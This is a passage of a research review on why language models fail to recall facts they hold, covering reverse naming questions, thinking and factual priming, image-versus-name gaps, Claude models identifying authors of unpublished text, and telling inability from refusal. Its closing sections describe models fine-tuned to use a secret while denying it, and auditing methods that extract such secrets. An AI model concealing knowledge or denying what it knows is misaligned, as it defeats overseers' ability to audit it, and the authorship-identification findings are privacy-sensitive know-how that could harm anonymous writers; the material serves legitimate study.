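On single answers, the meaningless text accounted for most of the gain. The bottom row covers slightly fewer questions (975 and 961), but the difference is too small to change this result. Part of the gain could come from having thinking switched on, since training may have made the model better at answering in that setting. To test this, the researchers also used the sentence just once, which did worse than repeating it, so the added length does help.

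In one case, the model was asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without thinking, but gave the correct year, 2018, when it thought first. In its thinking, it only restated the question and planned a search it could not run, adding no new facts. The repeated sentence also led to 2018, while the single sentence led to a wrong answer.

Adding filler improved results on SimpleQA-Verified until the input was about 2,048 tokens long, but results got worse at 4,096 and beyond. Over repeated attempts, no amount of filler matched real thinking, so the content of the text must matter too.

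### Related facts, true and false

The researchers next had a language model extract the facts from Gemini's thinking. They removed anything already in the question, along with any statement that linked an answer to the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered again, with the remaining facts either in the prompt or in place of its thinking. Both versions did considerably better than filler of the same length, and the facts recovered most of the improvement that thinking had produced over repeated attempts. The researchers call this *factual priming*.

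In the researchers' example, Gemini was asked "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" Without thinking, it answered Jitari Malla. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then turned thinking off and supplied the list of kings without the statement that Birendra was the tenth. Gemini still answered correctly, but when given filler instead, it named the seventh king. The list probably helps because texts about Nepal's kings tend to name them in order, which makes the tenth a likely continuation after the ninth.

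A list of facts could also help by containing the name, because the filter kept facts that mentioned the right answer without tying it to the question. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the gain shrank but stayed well above the gain from filler, so copying explains only part of it.

Models can also prime themselves with falsehoods. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini with web search to check each fact in 100 samples of thinking per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the answers were right when every fact in the thinking was true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

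Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared samples for the same question. They plotted accuracy after false facts against accuracy after true ones and got lines with slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. This effect is much weaker than the pooled figures suggest. Some questions had only ten samples in a group, and random noise in groups that small would flatten the line somewhat by itself. The researchers also did not insert false facts to test their effect, so a false fact may partly be a symptom of weak knowledge rather than a cause of the error.

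Keeping only the samples whose facts were all true raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This filter would be hard to use in a closed-book setting, since a system that can look up every fact in its thinking could look up the answer instead.

### Proposing names and checking them

On a naming question, thinking also lets the model write its own list of names to choose from, like the options in a multiple-choice question. Chaudhry and colleagues give a complete example from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they had fine-tuned on invented people. The training text for the people in this test always put the name first. The question described a record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. The table shows some of the names in the model's thinking, in order.

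| Name proposed | Description recalled | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Cassidy Hammond | Architect of a floating city | No |
| Tessa Montgomery | Hoverboard racer | No |
| Valerie Archer | Oceanographer who found an underwater city | No |
| Dominic Mullins | Free-diver who swam with the Kraken | Yes |
| Theodore Sterling | Free-diver who reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench | No |

The model considered 22 other people before Mullins and several more after him, then answered "Dominic Mullins". It checked each candidate in the trained direction, from name to description, so this is a rough version of the search by Bayes' rule, with a couple of dozen candidates instead of every possible name.

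The checks were not always accurate. The model described both Maxwell Alderwood and Anneliese Worley as the author of a mystery series called "Celestial Detective". It also credited Kyle Northwood with someone else's restaurant chain before correcting itself. Some of this may be imitation, because the examples the model learned from included deliberate mistakes followed by corrections. The errors didn't matter here, but they could have if the question had been about a novelist.

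Propose-and-check succeeds only if the model proposes the right name, accepts it, and doesn't settle on a wrong one. Suppose a model proposes 25 of 120 names at random, which gives it a 21% chance of including the right one. If it also has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of wrongly accepting each incorrect name, then after 22 incorrect names there is a 36% chance that it has accepted at least one. A long search therefore needs very reliable checks.

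### Training a model to search

Chaudhry and colleagues taught the model this habit in three stages. They first fine-tuned it on facts about 120 invented people, 60 of whom appeared only with the name first. Then another Gemini model, which had the right answers, wrote a few examples of thinking for it to imitate. They instructed this second model to recall only facts about whichever person it was considering, and to guess names and check them if that failed. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many responses and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained on 30 of the 60 name-first people in this stage and kept the other 30 for the test.

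Thinking helped on those 30 people, though less than putting the facts in the prompt, and first-attempt accuracy was low. The success rate was higher with 16 attempts, but 16 random picks from 120 names would include the right one about one time in eight, so first-attempt accuracy is the better guide to what the model can do. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning without thinking on these people, so the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't fully isolate the effect of thinking.

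Allen-Zhu and Li found that writing text before the answer didn't help their models with inverse search, probably because the models would have had to search 100,000 people and no one had trained them to propose and check names.

Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether the skill transfers to new knowledge by fine-tuning the model on two invented taxonomies of 350 categories each and using reinforcement learning on only one. The thinking model did about as well on the other taxonomy. It was particularly good at combining facts, such as inferring that dogs are warm-blooded because they are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. The alternative method of adding inferred facts to the training text did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the second taxonomy, because nobody had added inferred facts about it.

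Transfer was weaker for reversals that no chain of other facts could solve. On these reversals, the thinking model beat the rival method but was again far behind a model with the facts in its prompt. The two taxonomies also had the same structure and similar questions, so the experiment doesn't show that a model trained this way would get better at naming real people.

### Better recall without thinking

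Some of the benefit of reinforcement learning is unrelated to search. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B to think before answering trivia questions and rewarded right answers. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new trivia questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Its thinking grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average. On questions it got right only after training, the model often just stated the right answer sooner.

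In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer without thinking first, rewarding correct answers. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 13 to 16 points, more than the same models gained from a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy on *SimpleQA*, which started at about 5% or less, did not meaningfully improve.

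The training mainly made the model more likely to give right answers it had rarely given before. The original models could usually produce the same facts within 256 attempts. The trained model was right about 52% of the time when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 samples before training, and 6% to 13% of the time when it had never appeared. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) adds evidence that the skill is general, since training on rare facts helped the model produce common facts, involving other relations, that it previously couldn't.

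A model that fails to name someone directly may therefore need different training rather than more time to think. However, none of these three studies tested reverse questions separately, and reinforcement learning has little to reward if the name almost never appears in the model's samples.

### Getting back to an earlier line

A model can sometimes reach earlier text through a phrase that occurs more than once. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *RECALL* with the American national anthem. GPT-4 could give the line that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", but it failed when they gave it that next line and asked for the one before. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help.

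One explanation of how a model can get back to an earlier word relies on *cycle tokens*, words that appear both before and after a passage. Suppose that a model learns the sequence 79, 155, 264, 79. It can't go straight from 264 back to 155, but it can go from 264 to 79, and then from 79 to 155. A small transformer trained on 100 such sequences learned to do this every time.

The route is less reliable when the repeated item has several continuations. If 79 came before three different numbers, the model picked the right one a third of the time. If the training data also contained 264, 79 and then some other number, the model followed that sequence and never returned to 155.

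For real texts, Nwadike and colleagues propose first asking the model for the lines around the given one, or for everything it knows about that line, and then asking it to find the preceding line in what it has just written. With GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, this worked for every famous speech, poem and nursery rhyme they tried.

It is less clear that the repeated phrases help produce the answer. A model that recognises a line from the anthem could simply recite the anthem from the beginning. The researchers acknowledge that tracing an answer to particular cycle tokens would require examining the model's internals more closely. Their texts are also among the most widely copied in English, whereas a model is unlikely to have memorised an obscure person's biography.

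The same idea could help with a naming question. A model that can't go from the Boardwalk to Oasis might go from the Boardwalk to Manchester, then to the city's well-known bands, and then check where each band first played. Like the repeated phrase, the city narrows the list of names to propose.

### Where more thinking stops helping

Thinking takes time and money, and additional thinking soon brings little improvement. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how long 14 models thought about closed-book questions. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over six points on SimpleQA when their thinking limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the lower limit had cut their thinking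 short, but they gained nothing more at 2,048. These results are compatible with the benefits that Gekhman and colleagues found, because some thinking can be much better than none even if more thinking doesn't help further.

If the weights contain nothing about a fact, no amount of thinking can supply it, because the text comes from the same weights. Zhao and colleagues make this precise with a lower bound on the error rate. For a question with m equally likely answers,

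error rate ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) ÷ log m

where I measures how much information the trained model contains about the answer. With 1,000 possible names and I = 0, the model must be wrong at least 90% of the time. (The bound is loose, since random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time.) A recall failure is different, because the information is there. What limits the model then is whether it ever proposes the name. An invented person was one of 120, but a real question may have millions of possible answers, and an obscure name may not come up in any affordable amount of thinking.

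A search tool can supply names the model would never propose. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find information, longer thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it could search. Without search, longer thinking made its output nearly 20 times as long but didn't improve accuracy, and the share of wrong answers rose by more than ten percentage points.

When GPT-OSS-20B thought longer about SimpleQA questions, 95% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one example, the model first wrote that a researcher had "maybe" received an honour in 2005. It then invented supporting details, wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the date, and gave 2005 as its answer, which was wrong.

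Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also report that wrong answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through the thinking at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. But the thinking was over eight times longer at high effort, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more text. The model then wrote far more text in which it could have rejected the wrong answer, but it mostly repeated it.

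## Gaps between names, writing style, images and languages

A model can fail to recall a fact it knows even when the question goes in the usual direction, from the entity to the fact. Many vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, do better on "In which country is the Perito Moreno Glacier?" than on "In which country is this glacier?" with a photograph, even when they can name the glacier in the photograph. Word order can't explain the difference, because both questions go from the glacier to Argentina.

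### Property questions about a picture

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, measured the gap with pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos. They asked each model to name the subject of every picture and kept only the subjects it named correctly. They then asked the model for facts about each of those subjects, once using the name and once using the picture.

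| Model | Subjects it could name | Accuracy from the name | Accuracy from the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE 8B (CLIP image encoder) | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE 8B (SigLIP image encoder) | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% |

Each row covers a different set of subjects, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

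These models could name the person in a picture and could often recall a fact about a person from the name, but they had trouble going from the picture to the fact in one step. A common mistake was to stop at the first step and name the person pictured when asked for that person's spouse or parent. Some pictures contained hints, such as a French team shirt when the question was about a player's native language, so the gap might have been a little larger without such hints.

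Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, found that 11 of 14 models scored lower from pictures than from names. They also excluded any picture that the model misidentified. LLaVA-MORE 8B scored 23% from pictures, while the text-only model it was built on scored 41% from names. Pixtral-Large, with 124 billion parameters, scored 56% from pictures against 68% from names, so size alone doesn't remove the gap. GPT-4o lost only four points, the two Gemma 3 models lost nothing, and the largest Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better from pictures.

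Part of the difference in the LLaVA and Pixtral models might be forgetting, because the training that taught them to use images could have damaged some of the facts they had already learned. Cohen and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because it used the same weights for both versions of each question.

### Late identification

Both papers attribute the gap to how late the model identifies the entity in a picture. When a question contains a name, the model gathers facts about the entity in its early layers, at the tokens of that name. A separate network, the image encoder, converts a picture into a series of image tokens, which at first don't resemble the tokens of any name. If the model identifies the Perito Moreno Glacier only in its middle layers, it has already passed the layers that would have supplied "Argentina", and it can't use them again until it generates another token.

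Venhoff and colleagues looked for this inside five models. They trained simple classifiers to read off the subject of a picture from the model's internal state at each layer. In three LLaVA models, which had large gaps, the classifiers did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply from the middle onwards. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which had small gaps or none, they did well from the start. (The pictures came from 50 ImageNet categories, which are kinds of thing rather than particular people or places.)

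They also tried to repair the LLaVA models. For each model, they took 100 questions that it answered wrongly when shown the picture but that its text-only counterpart answered correctly when given the name. They copied the output of the text model's early feed-forward layers, at the tokens of the name, into the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the errors on average, compared with 16% when they copied the same output to a random position. That supports the timing account, but the comparison is somewhat biased in its favor because the method chose the position that moved the LLaVA model most towards the text model's answer, which was always correct on these questions.

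Cohen and colleagues report the result that is hardest to reconcile with the timing account. In the two LLaVA-MORE models, they froze the internal states of the image tokens at an early layer and checked whether the model could still name the subject. If late identification causes the gap, it should be smaller for subjects the model could still name, since it had identified them early. The gap was instead larger for these subjects in both models, at 18.2 percentage points versus 15.4 for the rest in one model and 18.3 versus 17.0 in the other.

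The models were also more accurate on the early-identified subjects when given their names, so their accuracy had further to fall. As a share of accuracy with the name, the loss was 41% for early-identified subjects and 44% for the others in the first model, and 44% and 50% in the second. Early identification therefore helps slightly at best. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the image tokens may carry the identity early on, but that it may reach the question tokens only in the middle layers. If so, the delay comes from moving the information rather than from working out what the picture shows.

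Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, report results compatible with this in PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter model. The image tokens changed little from layer to layer, and the model attended to them most in layers near the end. However, the tests used captions and object counting, so they did not directly measure factual recall.

If the model works out the name too late to use it, writing the name down should help, because the model can then start again from text. Venhoff and colleagues asked the models to reason before answering, and scores from pictures usually rose more than scores from names. Pixtral 12B went from 36% to 48% with pictures and from 41% to 45% with names. GPT-4o went from 73% to 79% with pictures, matching its new score with names. LLaVA-1.5 7B got slightly worse. The gain in the stronger models resembles the gain from thinking when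 models answer reverse questions.

### When the name is the missing step

Discarding misidentified pictures isolates recall but hides how often identification fails. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, kept and sorted those cases. They tested four open models on popular entities and on plant and animal species, after dropping questions that any of the models could answer when given a blank image.

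The researchers tested identification through recognition. A model passed if it answered yes to "Is this a Pale Tussock Moth?" and no to three similar questions that named the wrong species. If it passed but got the factual question wrong, the researchers asked the factual question again with the name included and the picture still there.

| Outcome | Popular entities | Species |
|---|---|---|
| Model didn't reliably recognise the entity | 9–23% | 6–26% |
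| Recognised it, failed from the picture, succeeded with the name | 14–21% | 13–21% |
| Recognised it, failed both ways | 37–38% | 51–64% |

The middle row is the elicitation gap. It is much smaller than the bottom row, so most of the errors in this experiment would have happened with the name as well. Some of the middle row is probably luck, because the scheme never counts the opposite case, in which a model succeeds from the picture but would have failed with the name. Failing both ways doesn't prove ignorance either, because a third cue might have worked. Vo and colleagues present their labels as the outcomes of particular tests.

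Models trained to think before answering seem to fail at a different point. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, with 9 to 30 billion parameters, on 1,257 questions that referred to an entity only through a picture. A language model classified 76.3% of the wrong answers as mistaking the entity for another. When the researchers replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly.

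This makes sense if thinking fixes the timing problem. A model that writes the right name can recall the fact from it in the ordinary way, so most remaining errors come from writing the wrong name. Harder questions would presumably have left more errors where the model didn't know the fact, as in Vo and colleagues' results.

Min and colleagues then tested what helps a model find the name, using questions that it answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. They took reasoning that had ended in a wrong name, inserted a sentence just before that name first appeared, and let the model continue. A distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised accuracy by 13.3 points over inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1. When the sentence was inserted just after the wrong name, the detail still added 7.2 points and the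 description added nothing.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of looking closely, because the researchers kept a detail only if another model could name the entity from the text alone. Inserting the detail therefore also gives the model a written question that is known to be answerable. The experiment shows that a good written clue helps, but not how often a model could find one itself. Training two small models to look for clues raised their average naming accuracy by about two points, roughly one point more than rewarding right answers alone.

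### Recognising an author from unpublished text

A passage of writing can also cue a name. In 2026 several writers pasted their own unpublished text into Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, and asked who had written it. These are anecdotes with small samples, from curious people who had a lot of writing online. They are still interesting because the text contained no name and often no biographical facts.

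The most careful of them is Järviniemi's *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* ("truesight" is slang for inferring who wrote something). Järviniemi is a Finnish researcher with a doctorate in number theory who has competed in mathematics and posts on the online forum LessWrong. He used text from the previous month, written after the model's training data ended. He switched off the model's built-in reasoning but asked it to reason in its response.

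| Text | Opus 4.7 named him | Opus 4.6 named him |
|---|---|---|
| Two short messages about these experiments, translated from Finnish | 12 of 30 | 3 of 6 |
| 500 words in English on building a bot for a card game | "Consistently" | 0 of 6 |
| 500 words in English on the philosophy of science | "Consistently" | 0 of 6 |
| 300 words in Finnish proving Pythagoras's theorem | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The short messages are the most striking demonstration but the weakest evidence. Of the 18 samples that didn't name him correctly, 17 named another Finnish writer and one gave his surname with the wrong first name. One of the messages mentions a list of Finns. A model that inferred only that the author was a Finn interested in testing AI systems, then picked at random between two names, would have done about as well. Opus 4.6, which did much worse on the longer texts, had a similar success rate on the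 short messages.

An Estonian writer replied to the post with similar tests on his own messages, one of which was an accidental control. When he changed a reference to Estonia into one to Finland, the model named him in five of ten samples and Järviniemi in the other five, so it could produce Järviniemi's name from someone else's prose. In his other tests, the model named him in seven of ten samples when the text mentioned a research training programme, and in one of ten for each of two other messages.

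The results for the longer texts are harder to dismiss. Järviniemi had published code for the card game at about the time the training data ended, so he removed the paragraph about it, and the model still named him six times out of six. With the philosophy text, he cut sentences from the end until the model stopped identifying him. Removing one sentence took the count from six of 12 to none of 12. He takes this to suggest that the model uses style as well as subject matter, since the sentence stood out mainly for its wording. But he was looking for the point where identification failed, and would have found one wherever it lay. The result for the proof suggests that subject matter can be enough, because he remained the model's top guess after the text was translated into English, which removes much of the style but leaves the competition-style mathematics.

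### What the near-misses suggest

In the sample that gave the right surname but the wrong first name, "Oliver" instead of "Olli", the model seems to have partly recalled the name. Järviniemi is an unusual surname, which a model would be unlikely to produce by simply listing Finnish names. In 14 of the 30 samples, the model also mentioned a different man called Oliver in its reasoning and immediately rejected him as not Finnish. Järviniemi suspects that the model recognises him more strongly than the score implies but for some reason can't produce his first name.

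This would fit the evidence that models often go wrong at the start of an answer and then complete the wrong name. If "Olli" and "Oliver" are both candidates at the first token, the model could choose the more common name even when it has identified the right person. But this is a guess, because outsiders can't see the probabilities. Alternatively, the model might name the other Oliver whenever somebody asks it about a text on AI, in which case the 14 mentions have nothing to do with Olli. Counting how often it names an Oliver for text by other Finnish writers would help settle which explanation is right.

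The 17 answers that named another Finn are a different kind of near-miss. They show that the model had narrowed the author down to a small group, which it could do from the content. Such answers are equally likely whether the model failed to recall Järviniemi or never connected the text with him.

Järviniemi doesn't report asking the model about himself by name, which would be needed to call any of this an elicitation gap. He writes that Opus 4.7 knows him well and that his name is among the first it gives when asked about Finnish mathematics competitors, but that is also a naming question, with a different cue. In one of the test messages, he says that Claude found it trivial to choose him from a list of about 20 Finns. Success with a list and partial success without one is the pattern a recall failure would produce. However, his remark about the list is informal and gives no counts, and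 he doesn't say whether the list included the other Finn whom the model kept naming.

### More self-tests, and what they lack

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Opus 4.7 identified her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a university application essay she had written 15 years earlier. ChatGPT identified her from the review and the essay but not from the other three texts. To rule out that the model was using her account details, she repeated the tests through Anthropic's API and a friend repeated them on his own computer.

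Piper doesn't report counts of repeated attempts, and her failures are more useful than her successes. The model couldn't name friends of hers who had published little under their own names. Instead, it named other people from the same circle, and its guesses for one friend's messages included Piper. She concludes that people pick up habits of style from their friends. A reader of the article offered another explanation: the model associates the guessing game with Piper, who had played it with earlier models, and so guesses her name first whatever the text.

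Patrick Stevens tried to rule out this kind of explanation in *Claude knows who you are*. He wrote a new passage about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject he had hardly mentioned online, and reports that Claude reliably named him. Claude didn't name him when given the request without the passage. The check is sensible, but he also gives no counts and doesn't report what Claude says when the same request comes with someone else's jiu-jitsu passage.

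That comparison is the main thing missing from all three tests. If a model often names Piper for text she didn't write, naming her correctly is weaker evidence that it recognizes her style. A controlled test would collect new passages on the same topics from many authors, including obscure ones, give the model each passage with the same prompt a fixed number of times, and count how often it gave each name correctly and incorrectly. It would also ask the model about each author by name, which is needed to tell whether the model is better at identifying some people from their prose than at describing them, or the reverse.

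### What models recall when given a name

In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) introduce NameRank, a score based entirely on asking models about entities by name. They gave 36 models the names of 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities, each with a short description such as a job and field, and asked what the models knew about each one. Another language model graded the responses, counting only those that gave a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess from the description. An entity's score is the share of the 36 models that gave such a fact, so 0.25 means that nine did.

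This is recall from a name, since the model has to produce the fact, although Li and Shi call it recognition. Invented people and tools scored 0.02 or less, so lucky guesses had little effect. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12, ordinary working researchers 0.40 and named machine-learning methods 0.92. Engineers credited on GPT-5's system card, a long safety document, averaged 0.09.

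Works scored higher than the people who made them in seven of the ten pairs that Li and Shi could compare. In the other three, the person was already well known for other things. In the most common pattern, responses about the person mentioned the work, but responses about the work did not mention the person. This resembles a naming gap, but the models had only about 150 words to say what they knew, so they may have left out creators they could have named if asked.

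*A NameRank Case Study of Jarrett Ye and FSRS*, apparently by Ye himself, compares several of these cues. Ye created FSRS, an algorithm that schedules flashcard reviews. Of 37 models, 31 could say something specific about FSRS, but only 14 could do so about Ye when given his name. When the question also called him the creator of FSRS, the number rose to 28, and no model got worse. Only ten responses named him without being given his name.

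The rise from 14 to 28 may come from stored knowledge about Ye that the cue unlocked, or it may come from knowledge about FSRS, since a model that has just read that Ye created FSRS can describe the algorithm and get credit for knowing him. Li and Shi ran the same test on 11 creators and found no average improvement (a change of −0.01), with small gains only for the two least known. Their grader gave no credit for repeating the added clause, while an earlier scoring method that gave credit for this had shown an apparent gain. Asking "Who created FSRS?" would be a better test than either experiment of whether the model can get from FSRS to Ye's name.

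A model's claim to know somebody, or not to, is weak evidence of what that model has stored. Li and Shi had models choose which of two entities they recognised better, and the combined rankings had a correlation of 0.83 with the NameRank scores. But each model's own ranking followed how widely known a name was among all the models, and had almost no relation to what that model had said about the entities it knew.

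### Names and facts across languages

A model might also recall a fact more easily in the language in which it learned that fact. Li and Shi repeated their questions in Chinese for 240 entities, and no group's average score changed by more than 0.04, though scores for some little-known people with Chinese names rose by up to about 0.14. An earlier scoring method, which rewarded responses for covering more of a reference answer, had shown a sizeable advantage for Chinese questions about groups with Chinese names. Much of that advantage came from the scoring method, because questions in Chinese drew longer answers, which could cover more of the reference.

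This is reassuring about names that a model knows well in both languages, but the test was easy. A model needed to give only one good fact, which could differ between languages. A group's average can also stay the same while individual scores rise and fall. A stricter test would use facts found only in Chinese text and facts found only in English text, and ask for each one in both languages.

NameRank does show a large difference by country. Computer science professors averaged 0.64 in the United States, 0.33 in China and 0.26 in India. Li and Shi attribute this to the amount of English text about each person, because among professors with similar citation counts, those at American universities with a bigger online presence also scored higher. Shared names are another likely cause. Earlier work by Li found that common East Asian surnames roughly halved a researcher's chance of being recognised,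 presumably because it is hard for a model to match a text to one of many people with the same name.

Two Chinese-language websites show that something can be widely used without its name spreading. One tracked appointments for American visas and had close to a million users at its peak, but it scored only 0.39, and equally low in Chinese. Li and Shi attribute this to people telling each other what the site did and rarely using its name. If so, the models' training text may describe the site more often than it names it, and asking about the site by name is a poor way to find out what the models know about it.

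## Telling inability to name from refusal and concealment

When a model reads an unsigned column and replies that it can't say who wrote it, the reply has several possible causes. The model may be unable to infer the author's name from the prose. It may reach a name with little confidence and abstain because its training discouraged guessing. It may be following a rule against identifying people, even those it could name. Or somebody may have trained it to withhold this particular name. The reply could be identical in all four cases.

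### Stated reasons

The wording of a refusal doesn't reliably show its cause. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, counts any refusal to answer as abstention, whether the model says it can't assist, mentions a risk or admits a lack of knowledge. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) defines a refusal by the system prompt, the user's request and the model's output, so a reply can count as one whatever the model knows. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) labels the main reason a refusal gives, ignoring stock phrases such as "As an AI", but the stated reason may not be the real one. Even when models correctly named Piper, she found that the reasons they gave were often nonsense.

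*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports many such replies from a large test of author naming. Each model received a single text, with no search tool or list of candidates. The texts were either private or newer than most of the models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 declined the task or called the author anonymous in 162 replies. Only 50 of these mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person. Most of the "anonymous" replies cited a lack of evidence.

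The number of refusals also depended heavily on how the researchers accessed the model. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but only 14 when they used the ordinary programming interface. The weights were presumably the same, so inability can't explain the roughly 300 additional missing answers. Claude Code adds its own instructions to the prompt, which may be the reason. The model might still have named those authors incorrectly, since it was right about only 31% of the comments overall.

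### Tests that separate "cannot" from "will not"

The table shows what each cause should lead to if it acts alone. These are predictions, not results.

| Cause | Open question | Four names to choose from | Told that a guess is fine | Told that the author consents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't recall the name | Wrong names | Above chance | More wrong names | No change |
| Recalls it weakly and abstains | "I'm not sure" | Above chance | Often the right name | Little change |
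| Follows a privacy rule | Declines | Declines | Still declines | The right name |
| Trained to withhold this name | Denies knowing it | Declines or avoids the right name | Still denies it | Still denies it |

A confident wrong name is evidence against refusal, because a model following a rule against naming people wouldn't name somebody else. But a model that doesn't know the right name can also give a wrong one, so the tester still needs the multiple-choice question. A score well below chance on that question could mean that the model is avoiding the right name, but a model that concealed its knowledge by choosing at random would look ignorant.

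In the last two columns of the table, the instructions change but the question stays the same. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) uses this design for questions about pictures, keeping each picture and question fixed while varying an added instruction. One version told the model to refuse if the picture didn't contain enough evidence, and another told it to refuse only harmful requests. All the questions were harmless, so a refusal on safety grounds had to come from the instruction rather than the picture.

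A reply to *Claude knows who you are* describes an informal version of this test for author naming. The user told Claude Opus 4.7 that they had written the passage themselves, so identifying its author would violate nobody's privacy. The model accepted this and named the user. The informal version has two weaknesses. Nobody reported what the model did without the reassurance, and the reassurance itself reveals that the author runs such experiments on AI models, which is a clue to who they are.

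Giving a model the writer's name can show whether it has anything to recall. Desai and colleagues gave models only a writer's name or username, asked them to rate their familiarity with that person from 0 to 3, and compared the ratings with the results of the naming test. Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon named the writer of 58% to 61% of texts by people they had rated 3, but only 1% to 4% of texts by people they had rated 0. When a model doesn't name a writer it rated 0, the reason is therefore probably ignorance, but its failure to name a writer it rated 3 needs another explanation.

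The ratings may partly measure fame. One model's ratings also predicted another model's accuracy, and Li and Shi found that models' claims to recognise somebody tracked that person's fame more closely than the models' own knowledge. Still, among Reddit accounts that had posted about equally often, Opus 5.5 identified 17% to 56% of those it had rated as familiar and at most 14% of the others. The method also assumes that the model answers questions about familiarity honestly, which a model trained to conceal something would not do.

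Repeated sampling gives another kind of evidence, because wrong names that change from run to run suggest guessing, while a wrong name that stays the same suggests a false association or possibly concealment. Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments. It was right all five times on 25% of them, wrong all five times on 63%, and right only some of the time on the rest, about one comment in eight. The wrong names mostly changed between runs. By subtraction, the model gave the same wrong name every time for less than 8% of the comments.

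### Evidence from inside the model

Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing on principle look only partly different inside a model, which makes the cause of a refusal harder to identify. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares the two on matched sets of prompts and describes a shared commitment to refuse, to which the model then adds features specific to the type of refusal. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that abstentions due to ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and safety have partly shared *directions*, which are patterns in the internal state that push a model towards abstaining.

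A detector that only picks up the shared part would show that the model is about to refuse, which the tester will see anyway. One that picks up the specific part could help identify a privacy rule. Neither would show whether the model has stored the name. Researchers would need something like the probe in *Inside-Out* to find that out. Outsiders can't run any of these methods on Claude or GPT.

### Models trained to keep a secret

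Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned open models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it, so the reason these models don't state it is known. A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to work out the secret. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it the output of one elicitation method at a time.

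| Model | Secret | How the model uses it | Auditor's task | Success of the best methods after a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints in a guessing game | Name the word in one guess | Low |
| Side constraint | A coded instruction in the prompt | Follows the instruction | Describe it in five guesses | Over 90% |
| User gender | Whether the user is male or female | Fits its advice to the user | Choose one of two | Over 90% |

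The researchers first checked that the fine-tuned models had learned their secrets. On tasks that required the secret, these models did far better than the original models and about as well as the original models did with the secret in their prompt.

Among the elicitation methods that used only the model's text, the two that reached 90% both started a sentence for the model to finish. One began the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", and the other had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy might not apply. More random sampling and long prompts full of examples of an assistant revealing secrets helped little.

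Other methods used the model's internal states. The *logit lens* shows which tokens a model's middle layers would predict if they had to produce the output. *Sparse autoencoders* break an internal state into features that people can interpret. Both usually helped the auditor, but less than starting the sentence did. An important reason, according to Cywiński and colleagues, is that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret shows up in its internal states only some of the time. Finding no trace of a name while a model refuses is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know it.

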